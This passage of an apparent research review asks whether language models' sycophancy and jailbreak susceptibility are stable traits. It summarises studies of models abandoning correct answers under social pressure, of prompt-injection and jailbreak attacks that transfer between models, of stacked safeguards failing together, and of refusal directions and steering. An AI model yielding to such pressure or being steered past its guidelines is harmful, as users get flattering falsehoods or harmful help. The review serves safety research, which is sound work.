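| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 20% |

The four models rank in the same order in both columns. This would happen by chance only once in 24 times, although the last two are practically tied on stereotypes. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, so its rank is less certain. Where Tang and colleagues could examine a model's written reasoning, they found the correct position still there in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. Those models apparently had the right answer and gave in anyway, which is closer to being unwilling to defend it than failing to recognise it.

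Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, sent 350 prompts to eight variants of Google's Gemini, with and without system prompts that told the models to put truth before agreement. A Gemini model scored every response from 1 to 5 for sycophancy and for failure to refuse, and the two scores correlated at 0.36.

Across the 8,830 responses, the more sycophantic ones also tended to be more compliant. This is a comparison of individual responses, not of models, so it could hold even if all eight variants were equally susceptible. Some prompts may elicit both faults, and a strict system prompt may reduce both. The same judge also gave both scores at once, so its general impression of a response could have affected both.

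In many cases the model had nothing to refuse. Keough had four judges explain their scores for a sample of responses. In five of the seven prompt categories, 20% to 52% of the explanations noted that the user had asked for nothing harmful. For example, one user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow" and demanded praise. The model called the user a visionary and received the worst possible sycophancy score, but the response still counted as a refusal. About 19% of all responses scored 3 or more for sycophancy and also counted as refusals. The correlation of 0.36 is therefore poor evidence for or against a link between sycophancy and overrides.

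A correlation can reverse depending on whether a study compares different models or different languages within each model. *BrokenMath* (2025), a test of sycophancy in mathematical proofs, found that more capable models tended to be less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.68. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared six languages within each model and found that models tended to be more sycophantic in the languages where they were more accurate.

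### Different kinds of pressure

If models have a general tendency to yield, the ones that yield most to one kind of social pressure should also yield most to others. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* with 16 models that answer questions about medical images. After a model answered correctly, they sent it one of seven messages pressing it to reconsider, such as a rebuke from an expert or a hope for better news from a patient's family. They counted any change of answer as sycophancy.

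The paper's correlations between types of pressure vary widely. Warnings about serious consequences and doubts about image quality correlate at 0.80, and expert rebukes and emotional appeals at 0.74. But pressure from a senior consultant correlates at −0.51 with what the paper calls mimicry, a message that draws attention to one wrong option. The average over all 21 pairs is 0.35, or 0.50 without mimicry.

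However, these correlations don't match the rates the same paper lists for each model. Recalculating them from those rates gives 0.45 for mimicry and the senior consultant, not −0.51. All 21 recalculated correlations are positive and average about 0.74. GPT-4o, for example, gave way to each of those two pressures about a third of the time, while the medical model MedDR gave way to each about three-quarters of the time. The published correlations may come from a different set of models. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the −0.51 is weak evidence for separate weaknesses.

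The higher figures aren't good evidence for a trait either. MedDR changed its answer between 74% and 76% of the time under each of the seven pressures. A model that chose at random among the four options would abandon a correct answer 75% of the time. MedDR may give inconsistent answers even without pressure, and repeating the questions without pressure would have shown whether it does. A few models like this would raise every correlation in the table.

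*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that reason about images and found that which model was most resistant depended more on the form of the conversation than on the kind of pressure. When the question and the pressure arrived in one message, Gemini 3 Flash adopted the user's wrong answer least often under all five kinds of pressure. When the pressure came after the model had answered, Grok 4.2 did so least often under all five. Grok's average rate of adopting the wrong answer fell from 36.9% in the first condition to 10.8% in the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 40.1% to 51.2%.

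### Whether the model can check the claim

Yielding also depends heavily on how hard it is to check what the user says. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), scripted users pressed eight models three times in a row on 200 items, with the models' reasoning switched off. The models ended up endorsing the user's wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts. On logic puzzles, they did so in 6.4% of conversations when a single clue was enough to refute the user's answer, and in 48.0% when it took 12 or 16 clues.

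Models yielded on hard puzzles mostly when they couldn't solve them. They yielded in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't solve, but in only 3.5% of those about puzzles they could solve reliably. At maximum reasoning effort, neither of the two models tested yielded on any puzzle. A tester who saw only the overall rate might mistake lack of ability for sycophancy.

Yang and colleagues measured how much worse their statistical model fitted the data when they left out each influence. On their measure, leaving out the type of task worsened the fit by 0.485, leaving out the language model by 0.139 and leaving out the style of pressure by 0.009. They conclude that sycophancy should not be treated as a single property of a language model. But the 0.485 combines the effect of the task alone with any tendency of particular models to give way on particular tasks. The first has no bearing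 on whether there is a trait, while the second would be evidence against it.

The differences between models are more informative where nothing can be checked. Some items asked for an exact value that nobody has measured, and others asked the model to take one side of a contested policy. Yang and colleagues treat these as covered by trained rules about truthfulness and neutrality, so yielding on them is close to an override. Personal choices, such as a user's decision about their own wellbeing, have no such rule. The lowest and highest rates among the eight models were:

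| Request | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| State an unknowable figure | Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5, 0% | Gemini 3 Flash, 35.6% |
| Endorse a contested policy | Grok 4.3, 0.4% | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 51.4% |
| Endorse a personal choice | Grok 4.3, 38.6% | Gemini 3 Flash, 99.5% |

There is some sign of a link, since Grok is lowest in two rows and Gemini highest in two. But rules also matter, as the average across all eight models was 77.0% for personal choices and only 8.0% and 13.1% for the two kinds of request that a rule covers. Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed 44.2% of personal choices yet never stated an unknowable figure, so a model can be quite willing to please and still keep a particular rule. The results also depend heavily on the test, since Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant model in Islam and colleagues' single-message condition.

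A similar contrast can appear within one model between moral and factual questions. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave models arguments for positions at varying distances from their own on a seven-point scale. Qwen 3.7 Max moved readily towards nearby positions on moral dilemmas, but the same kind of argument did not move it at all on questions of fact.

Yielding to pressure looks more like a trait when we exclude cases where the model was already unsure of its answer. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models each question 50 or 100 times to see how consistently they answered, then suggested a new wrong answer. Depending on the subject, models switched on average 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points more often when their answers had varied than when they had not. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 77% of the time when its answers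 had varied and 7% of the time when it had always given the same answer.

Guo and colleagues report sycophancy rates on consistently answered questions for each of four subjects, two of them medical and the others economics and business. The models' rates in one subject correlate with their rates in another at about 0.90 on average, and Qwen 2.5 32B was the most sycophantic model in all four. This is limited evidence, since it covers seven models and one kind of pressure, but it suggests that a model's readiness to abandon an answer it is sure of carries over between subjects, as refusals do between topics of harm.

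### What a common factor would mean

If there were a common factor, each model would have a single score for how readily it gives way, and models with higher scores would tend to be more sycophantic, more conforming and easier to override. As in the factor analyses of safety tests, the correlation between any two of these behaviours would equal the product of their loadings on the factor.

Three behaviours are too few to test this. Suppose that sycophancy correlates at 0.56 with conformity and at 0.40 with overrides, and that conformity correlates at 0.35 with overrides (the last two figures are invented). Loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 reproduce all three correlations exactly. But three loadings can fit almost any three positive correlations, so the perfect fit means nothing. With a fourth behaviour, a single factor makes a prediction that can fail:

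$$r_{12}\,r_{34} = r_{13}\,r_{24} = r_{14}\,r_{23}$$

Here $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the first and second behaviours, and so on. Even then, a study of 15 models would estimate each correlation so imprecisely that the three products could differ a lot by chance.

None of the studies above measured all three behaviours in the same models, and two of the correlations between them only weakly constrain the third. If sycophancy correlated at 0.56 with conformity and at 0.50 with overrides, the correlation between conformity and overrides could still be anywhere from −0.44 to almost 1. Zhang and Chen's result therefore can't replace a direct comparison between conformity and rule-breaking.

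Even a factor that passed these tests could reflect the model's capability or the developer's overall effort on safety rather than a general readiness to give way. The same applies to the factors in safety tests.

An experiment on a single model would avoid most of these problems, because its size and developer would stay the same. Researchers could train the model to keep to correct answers when users dispute them, then test whether its guidelines had also become harder to override. They would need to include harmless requests to check whether the training had only made the model refuse more often in general. Ye and colleagues warn that a remedy for one form of sycophancy may not work on another, which makes it doubtful that this training would also reduce rule-breaking. If it did, that would be better evidence of a common cause than any of these correlations.

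## Attacks that work on more than one model

An attack found on one model often works on others. This is evidence that the models share a weakness, but the trait view is about stable differences between them.

### What transfer can show

If one wording gets every model to break its guidelines every time, it can't be used to rank the models by susceptibility. Its correlation with any other attack is also undefined, because the formula would divide by a standard deviation of zero.

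Susceptibility could also be a stable trait if attacks didn't transfer between models. Suppose model A has hundreds of weak points, spread across role-play, persuasion and ciphers, and model B has only a few of each kind. Even if no single prompt worked on both, A would be more susceptible than B to all three kinds of attack.

Some attacks work well on the model they target but fail on others. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes one kind, which makes a language model break its guidelines by changing the numbers it computes internally rather than the text it receives. The paper also gives a proof for a simple case, in which two networks produce the same output for every input but represent the inputs differently inside. An attack on one network's internals may not work on the other, even though both are equally susceptible to any attack on the input, including anything a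 user could type. A later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, uses the same idea to explain why attacks hidden in images tend not to transfer. Each model has its own way of converting images into internal numbers, whereas text reaches different models in a shared form.

The transfer of attacks between models counts against the most extreme patchwork view, that every weakness is unique to one model, but it is compatible with a milder version. Models learn from much the same text and similar examples of refusals, so they could all start with the same dozen unrelated weaknesses, and each developer could then fix a different few.

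The direction of transfer is more informative. If attacks differ in strength and models differ in resistance along a single scale, an attack that beats the most resistant model should usually beat the others too, while one that beats a weak model should often fail on a more resistant one. If the models' weaknesses were unrelated, an attack that beat a resistant model would be no more likely to work on other models than one that beat a weak model.

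### From resistant models to weaker ones

The largest test of whether attacks work on more than one model uses indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that a model handles for its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the model take a harmful action and conceal it from the user. The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

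The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models, but 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 succeeded more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus 4.5, where they succeeded 1% to 5% of the time.

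This is roughly what a single scale would produce. The order of the models was also fairly stable. Attacks succeeded least often against Opus, both in the competition (0.5%) and in the reruns (2.5%). Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, because it had the highest rate in the competition (8.5%) but two other models had higher rates in the reruns.

Part of the pattern may come from the scenarios rather than the models. Participants beat Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition, whereas they beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. The attacks that worked on Opus therefore all come from those 13, which may be scenarios where any model is easy to fool. Comparing attacks on strong and weak models within the same scenario would test this. Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which would make transfer look more common than it is.

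These attacks are also all of one broad kind, and their success rates still varied with the setting. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of attempts when the model was operating a computer through its screen, but in 8.9% when it was calling software tools.

*APort Vault* (2026), a test of AI agents that handle payments, seems at first to show the opposite. It replayed 2,809 attacks against 14 models at its middle levels of difficulty. Only 83 got any model to make a forbidden payment. Of those, 43 worked on exactly one model, and none worked on more than five. The paper concludes that a company could probably escape a known attack by switching models, but that switching would give it no general protection.

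These numbers are weaker evidence for the patchwork view than they look, because successes were so rare. Of more than 39,000 combinations of attack and model, 140 succeeded. If those successes had been spread randomly across the attacks, about three attacks would have worked on two or more models, but 40 did. The models therefore shared some weaknesses, although most attacks were too weak to reveal them. When the system prompt instead told the models to comply, 13 attacks worked on 13 of the 14 models.

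### Similar models

If models share weaknesses, more similar models should share more of them. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this on 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, whose weights anyone can download. They applied 33 kinds of attack to each of 313 harmful requests and collected ten responses from each model to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts. A judge scored every response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

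They measured an attack prompt in two ways. Its strength $\mu$ on a model is the average of the ten scores, and its success $\delta$ is the highest:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} s_j, \qquad \delta = \max(s_1,\dots,s_{10})$$

A prompt that produces nine refusals and one fully harmful answer has a strength of 0.1 but a success of 1. The ten scores ranged from 0 to 1 for nearly one prompt in five.

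To measure how similar two models are, Angell and colleagues gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the internal numbers that each model produced about four-fifths of the way through its computation. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts that the model represented most similarly. With $G_A$ and $G_B$ for the complete sets of links between prompts and their neighbours in models A and B, the similarity is the share of all links that the two models have in common:

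$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

If two models shared 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, they would have 50 links in common out of 150 per prompt, a similarity of 0.33. The measure compares only which prompts are neighbours, so it works even for models of very different sizes. Because the prompts are harmless, the similarity also can't simply reflect how the two models refuse.

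The researchers then measured how well a prompt's strength on one model predicts whether it succeeds on another, using AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They did this for all 380 pairs of source and target models, but averaged the two directions, which leaves 190 distinct pairs. Transfer was never weak between very similar models, but it ranged from weak to strong between dissimilar ones. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) described this as a loose correlation and noted that models from different families tend to be less similar. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. Transfer also increased when the researchers made models more alike, which shows the effect of similarity itself better than the correlation does.

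These results don't directly show whether some models are more susceptible than others, because AUROC doesn't measure what share of the prompts work on the target model. Suppose ten prompts have strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0 on the source model. AUROC is 1 if only the strongest prompt works on the target, a 10% success rate, and it is also 1 if all but the weakest work, a 90% success rate.

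An audience member at Angell's talk raised a related objection. A model would represent harmless prompts almost identically just before and just after refusal training, but it would refuse harmful requests only after the training. Angell accepted that such counterexamples are possible. Similar models may have the same weaknesses but differ greatly in how often they abandon their guidelines.

### Personas and ciphers

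A later version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that attacks that give the model a persona transferred far more often than attacks that put the request in a cipher. Its explanation is that attacks in ordinary language exploit ways of representing text that models share, whereas ciphers depend on quirks of particular models.

If this is right, some susceptibility is shared across attacks and some is specific to a particular attack, so neither the trait view nor the patchwork view is true of every attack. A tester who knew how a model responds to personas could infer something about its response to persuasion, but would need to test each cipher separately. Angell also suggested in the talk that different attacks may work through different mechanisms.

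The same difference could have two other explanations. One is that persona attacks work more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that personas succeed on 40% of requests on every model and ciphers on 5%, and that success on one model has no connection with success on another. Persona attacks will still transfer 40% of the time and ciphers only 5%. A fair comparison would measure how much more likely an attack is to work on a second model if it has worked on the first. In this example, success on the first model doesn't make either kind of attack more likely to work on the second.

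The other explanation is that the models differ in their ability to decode ciphers. The 20 models range from 500 million to 70 billion parameters, and the smallest probably can't decode most of them. Comparing only models that can decode a harmless message in the same cipher would remove this problem.

Persona attacks don't transfer to every model either. Angell reported that one well-known persona attack was among the most successful in the study but worked very well on only three to six of the 20 models. The attack had an average strength close to 0.9 on one of these, Qwen 2.5 7B, and was much less effective on most of the others. The susceptibility that models share is therefore a tendency across many attacks, with large exceptions.

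### Predicting a model from its neighbours

Similarity can also predict a model's overall susceptibility, which bears more directly on whether susceptibility is a stable trait. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) used only the models' responses. They sent the same requests to a large group of models and converted each response into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. They then placed the models on a kind of map, based on the average distance between each pair of models' responses. To estimate a new model's attack success rate, they placed it on the map and compared it with models whose rates were known.

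The test used 79 models and 2,622 prompts. In each of 200 rounds, the researchers used the known rates of 50 models to predict the rates of the other 29. The simplest baseline was the average rate of the known models, and a stricter one was the average for models from the same provider. A blend of the map's prediction and the new model's own results on five test requests beat both baselines. The map was most useful when few test results were available. The best blend gave the new model's own results a weight of 17% with one request and 84% with 50.

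A third method for comparison was the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, which gives each language model a single score and assumes that all items discriminate equally well. With ten or more requests, this score predicted susceptibility better than the map alone. Combining the two was better still. With five requests, the combination, which also used the language model's raw success rate, had an average error of 10.8 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for the Rasch score.

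The success of a one-number predictor is weak evidence for a trait, because the overall rate it predicted was also one number. The researchers drew the test requests at random from the same collection that defined that rate, so the score could predict the rate well even if it averaged two unrelated weaknesses. A proper test would estimate the score from persuasion alone and then use it to predict how often ciphers succeed.

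Helm and colleagues ran a similar test across topics of harm. Responses to requests on any one topic predicted success rates on the others better than the population average did, and for most topics better than the same-provider average. This agrees with the finding by Zhang, Patel and colleagues that models which help with one kind of harm tend to help with others. Responses to harmless requests from the same collection predicted success rates about as well as responses on a typical harmful topic. Helm and colleagues infer from this that the map reflects a general way of behaving rather than a weakness on particular topics, though that behavior could be strictness, capability or even writing style.

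Their results for defences suggest that strictness is part of the explanation. Each defence was an example of a refused request placed before the user's prompt. Under one judge, a defence chosen on the most similar model lowered the success rate of attacks on the target by 32.7 points, compared with 28.6 for one chosen on another model from the same provider. Under the other judge, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points. But when the researchers tested models with defences chosen for them, the share of harmless requests the models answered fell from 73% to 41%. This drop roughly matched the reduction in harmful answers, so the examples seem to have made the models refuse more requests of all kinds.

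Some of the predictions probably also succeed because the models are related. They beat the same-provider average, which shows that similarity between models is informative beyond the provider's name, but this baseline is fairly weak. One provider may offer both tiny and very large models, and where a provider had no other model among the known cases, the baseline was just the population average. A more convincing test would leave out all of a model's relatives, including those from other companies, before predicting its susceptibility.

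In one part of the study, the researchers held model family constant by giving Gemma 3 4B 100 different system prompts. The attack success rate ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%, and the map again helped the researchers identify the most susceptible versions. All 100 versions have the same weights, so neither family resemblance nor a fixed trait of the trained model can explain these differences. A model's position on the map depends on its current instructions as well as its training.

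Each attack was the last message of a longer conversation, sent without the earlier messages, so the predictions may not hold for attacks that build up gradually.

### When the request is the weak point

Some forbidden requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the attack, and this can make unrelated weaknesses look connected. Suppose any attack succeeds 90% of the time on half of the requests and 10% of the time on the other half. Two attacks that have nothing in common will both succeed on 41% of requests, compared with 25% if their successes were independent across all requests. The correlation between their successes will be 0.64, entirely because some requests are easier than others.

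Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured how large this effect can be. Their study concerns safeguards that developers place around a model, such as a filter for odd-looking text or a second model that checks requests and responses. Developers often stack several in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two safeguards let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same attack prompts, and their failures have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that gets past both is

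$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two safeguards that each let through 10% will together let through 1% if their failures are independent, but 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5.

The researchers tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, one at a time, using an automated attack that tailored its prompts for 100 harmful requests to each safeguard. They ran the whole experiment three times. One safeguard, the checking model, blocked nearly everything. Across the 15 possible pairs of the other six, the average correlation between two safeguards' failures on the same requests was 0.585. Taken alone, this would suggest that the safeguards share a substantial weakness.

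The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, mostly because some requests were easier to attack than others. Differences between requests explained 69% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, after allowing for the average strength of each safeguard. When the researchers controlled for how often each request succeeded with no safeguard, the average correlation between safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171. They also ran the attack several times with no safeguard, and the results of different runs correlated at 0.620. The failures of different safeguards therefore overlapped no more than the failures of the model with no safeguard did from one run to the next.

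Many of the correlations in effect compared Vicuna with itself, because four of the seven safeguards nearly always let the model's own response through unchanged on prompts from all the attacks. One attack succeeded 74% of the time on the unprotected model and 72% to 75% with five of the six safeguards.

The checking model cut the success rate to 3%, but when the researchers switched to another attack, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, 19% of attempts got past it. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's strength depends on the attack and on the model it protects. Testing the safeguards separately also overstated how well they worked together. Based on the requests that got past each of the six weaker safeguards separately, about 47% should have got past all six together, but 57% did. The gap may be partly because a request dropped out of the 47% estimate if the attack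 failed by chance in any of the six separate runs.

The request mattered less on Llama 2-7B, which refuses much more readily: the attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests. The request explained about 50% of the variance, and controlling for it lowered the correlation from 0.285 to 0.187. The 69% figure comes from one weakly protected model and one set of requests, so it can't be assumed to hold for models in general.

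The study had only two target models, too few to show whether some models are generally more susceptible than others. Its approach would still be useful for studies of transfer, because an attack prompt combines an attack method with a request. When a prompt works on two of the models that Angell and colleagues tested, the models may share a weakness to the method, or both may readily answer the request. This problem affects correlations between attacks across models less, because an easy request raises the attack success rate on every model.

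## Whether the failures share a cause inside the model

Susceptibility to one attack can correlate with susceptibility to another for several reasons, so the correlation alone doesn't establish a shared weakness. The trait view also requires that something inside a model makes it vulnerable to quite different attacks. Researchers have looked for such a cause by altering what a model computes, and by changing its training to see which weaknesses change together.

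### Activations and directions

For each token it processes, a language model computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and updates the list layer by layer. The list specifies a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, just as two numbers specify a point on a map. Researchers can average the points for many harmful requests and, separately, for many harmless ones. The line from the harmless average to the harmful one is a direction, and a new request's position along that line measures how closely the request resembles the harmful group.

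To compare two directions $u$ and $v$, researchers use the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine close to 0, so even 0.5 suggests that two directions have a good deal in common.

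A direction in a model's activations may separate two groups of requests without affecting what the model does. Researchers test for an effect by steering, which means pushing the activations along that direction while the model runs, and then checking whether its answers change.

### From one refusal direction to several

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed an early theory of why attacks succeed. They suggested that some attacks set a model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, which they called competing objectives, and that others use inputs, such as ciphers, that the model can handle but its safety training never covered. A model could resist one kind of attack but not the other, so the theory allows for at least two kinds of susceptibility.

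Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction largely controlled refusal in the models they studied. Strengthening it made a model refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it made the model answer harmful ones. *Minionese* (2026) describes how later work complicated this account. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that a model can still represent a request as harmful after an attack has suppressed the refusal.

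Different reasons for refusing also have different directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of request, ranging from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, typical pairs had a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to right angles. Yet steering along any of the 11 had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind. The refusals differed mainly in style. The direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while some others produced moral judgments.

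The effects look similar partly because most directions made the models refuse more than 90% of harmful and harmless requests alike in the main results, which would hide finer differences. Weakening the direction for safety refusals was more informative. It removed most of those refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were vague, impossible or based on treating the model as human. Joad and colleagues also broke the activations down into smaller features and found a core set shared by many kinds of refusal, plus others specific to one or a few kinds. This resembles a general factor with narrower factors beneath it, but it concerns the reasons for refusing, not the attacks that overcome a refusal.

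### Reversing attacks and predicting them

Two studies that compared attacks directly came to nearly opposite conclusions. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, started with 26 kinds of attack and 352 harmful requests. For each kind that worked well on a model, they averaged the change it made to the activations at the end of the request. They then subtracted each average from the activations while the model responded to previously successful attacks of every effective kind. If the attacks worked in unrelated ways, undoing the effect of one kind should have done little against the others.

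On Vicuna 13B, a correction derived from attacks that add a string of near-gibberish to the request stopped all 260 attacks in the test, most of which were of other kinds, including role-play and odd output formats. The table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded, averaged over all the corrections for each model. For the third column, the researchers first removed the part of each correction that lay along the harmfulness direction.

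| Model | Correction | Without harmfulness | Random push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |

With harmfulness removed, the corrections lost about 70% of their advantage over a random push on Llama 2 and both Vicuna models, about half on Qwen and almost none on MPT. So in most of these models, the attacks seem to share a tendency to make the request register as less harmful. This can't be the only mechanism, since the attacks with the strongest effect on harmfulness did not succeed most often.

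The corrections may also have worked partly by disrupting the model or making it stricter. They stopped almost every attack on Qwen, but its score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell by 16 percentage points. MMLU doesn't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, and the researchers left other benchmarks to future work. They also excluded attacks that use the simple ciphers Base64 and ROT13, which are the attacks one would most expect to work through a separate mechanism.

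Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tried to predict whether attacks would succeed rather than reverse them. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five models. (They count 10,800 attempts. The 300 beyond 35 × 300 may be the requests without any attack.) They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to make this prediction from the activations at the end of the prompt.

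The probes were right at least 70% of the time on new attempts that used methods included in their training, and more than 80% on three of the five models. When the researchers held one method out of training and tested the probe on it, average accuracy fell to between 41% and 64% on four of the models, where guessing would give about 50%. It stayed between 74% and 79% on Ministral 8B, which had no specific safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different features of the prompt, though they accept that their probes may have missed universal features.

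A probe can fail on a new method even if the methods share a cause. On Llama 3.1 8B, the typical method succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 40%, so a probe could do fairly well just by identifying the method. That would not help with a method absent from its training data. A new method might also shift all the activations, so that the probe still ranks attempts correctly but puts the line between success and failure in the wrong place. This would explain how accuracy can fall below chance.

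Steering with the probes gives firmer evidence that the features matter. On 100 plain harmful requests, the best defensive steering lowered average compliance from 21% to about 5%. But the probes it used were trained on many methods together, so the result doesn't show that each method has its own features.

### Separate routes to the same failure

Both studies could be right. The corrections may act on a late step that all the attacks have to get past, while the probes detected the different ways the attacks reach that step. Similarly, connecting a fire alarm's bell to a battery makes it ring whether the detector missed the smoke or the wire to the bell broke, so the ringing doesn't show which fault the alarm had.

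This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the attacks had similar effects on the activations. In the four models most vulnerable to attack, the average cosine similarity between two attacks' effects ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. The attacks' effects were much less similar to an unrelated direction for happiness, or to the effect of translating requests into Italian, which didn't work as an attack.

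Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found evidence of separate routes in Llama 3.1 8B, and a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B. They took successful attacks of three kinds and measured how far each prompt's activations lay along the harmfulness and refusal directions before the model began to answer:

| Attack | Harmfulness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Active | Suppressed |
| Rewording by a second model | Suppressed | Active |
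| Request disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The persona attack looks like a failure of willingness, in the behavioural sense that the model complied even though the request registered as harmful. The other two attacks look more like failures to recognise the harm.

In the rewording attack, the refusal direction was active but the model still complied, so this direction can't be all that decides the outcome. That is a problem for the idea of a single last step. Later, as the model wrote the forbidden answer, both signals became strong for the persona and rewording attacks and moderate for the disguised code. Chua and colleagues think the signals came too late to change what the model did.

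Chua and colleagues' persona result also seems to contradict Ball and colleagues, who found that successful attacks, including personas, lowered harmfulness as measured inside the model. The results may differ because the two groups measured at different layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are closely aligned at layer 12 and nearly at right angles at layer 27, where Chua and colleagues took their main measurements. Ball and colleagues used middle layers, and adding their harmfulness direction made models refuse harmless questions, so that direction may partly represent refusal.

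Models that accept images can also register harm without refusing. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, found that many forbidden answers contained safety warnings. A single direction, computed from one dataset, also separated successful from unsuccessful attempts, whether the harmful content was in the text or the image, or the attacker had altered the image. This favours a common mechanism, but the researchers derived the direction from requests with openly harmful text. Such requests are the easiest to recognise, so they probably make recognition look less important than it is.

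### Training against one kind of attack

If attacks exploit separate weaknesses, training a model against one kind should leave it open to the others. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, tested this with a defence that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It learns to strengthen or weaken a fifth of the attention heads, which are components that carry information from one part of a text to another. In one experiment, they trained it on just 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples, with all the harmful ones of a single kind. These are the shares of attacks that DeepSeek-7B rejected:

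| Harmful training examples | Human-written attacks | Optimised strings | Rewording by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 44% | 58% | 38% |
| Plain requests | 93% | 93% | 85% |
| Human-written attacks | 99% | 96% | 98% |
| Optimised strings | 90% | 97% | 83% |

Even training on plain requests, without any attacks, gave broad protection. Some protection was also specific to the attack, since training on optimised strings (text that an automated search adds to the request) helped less against rewording than training on human-written attacks did. Over-refusal doesn't explain the gains on this model, which refused 18% of harmless but harmful-looking requests before the training and 16% to 17% afterwards.

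Across five models, rejection averaged between 96% and 98% with each kind of training. The average covers nine kinds of prompt, but six are optimised strings and one is a plain request without an attack, so the prompts are less varied than they may seem. None specifically tests ciphers.

Standard fine-tuning, which changes the weights, often gave misleading protection. After training on 120 examples, Llama 3.1 rejected 97% of the attacks but answered only 10% of ordinary harmless requests.

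Two other defences also protected models against several kinds of attack. *Snare* (2026) trained models against optimised strings. Success rates fell from 38% to 4% for hand-written attacks, from 41% to 8% for attacks that rework the request's language, and from 17% to 6% for attacks written by a model. Chua and colleagues trained models so that harmfulness and refusal would become active together. The average success rate across four attacks fell by a factor of about 4.7 on both of their main models, and over-refusal did not increase.

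These results make it less likely that the correlations between attacks come only from developers fixing many faults one at a time. A little training of one kind can strengthen a model against several attacks, so developers who do more of it would probably produce models that are more resistant in general, and the common factor would then have a cause inside the models. These experiments show how researchers can change a model's susceptibility, but the differences between existing models may have arisen in other ways.

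### How often a model fails and where

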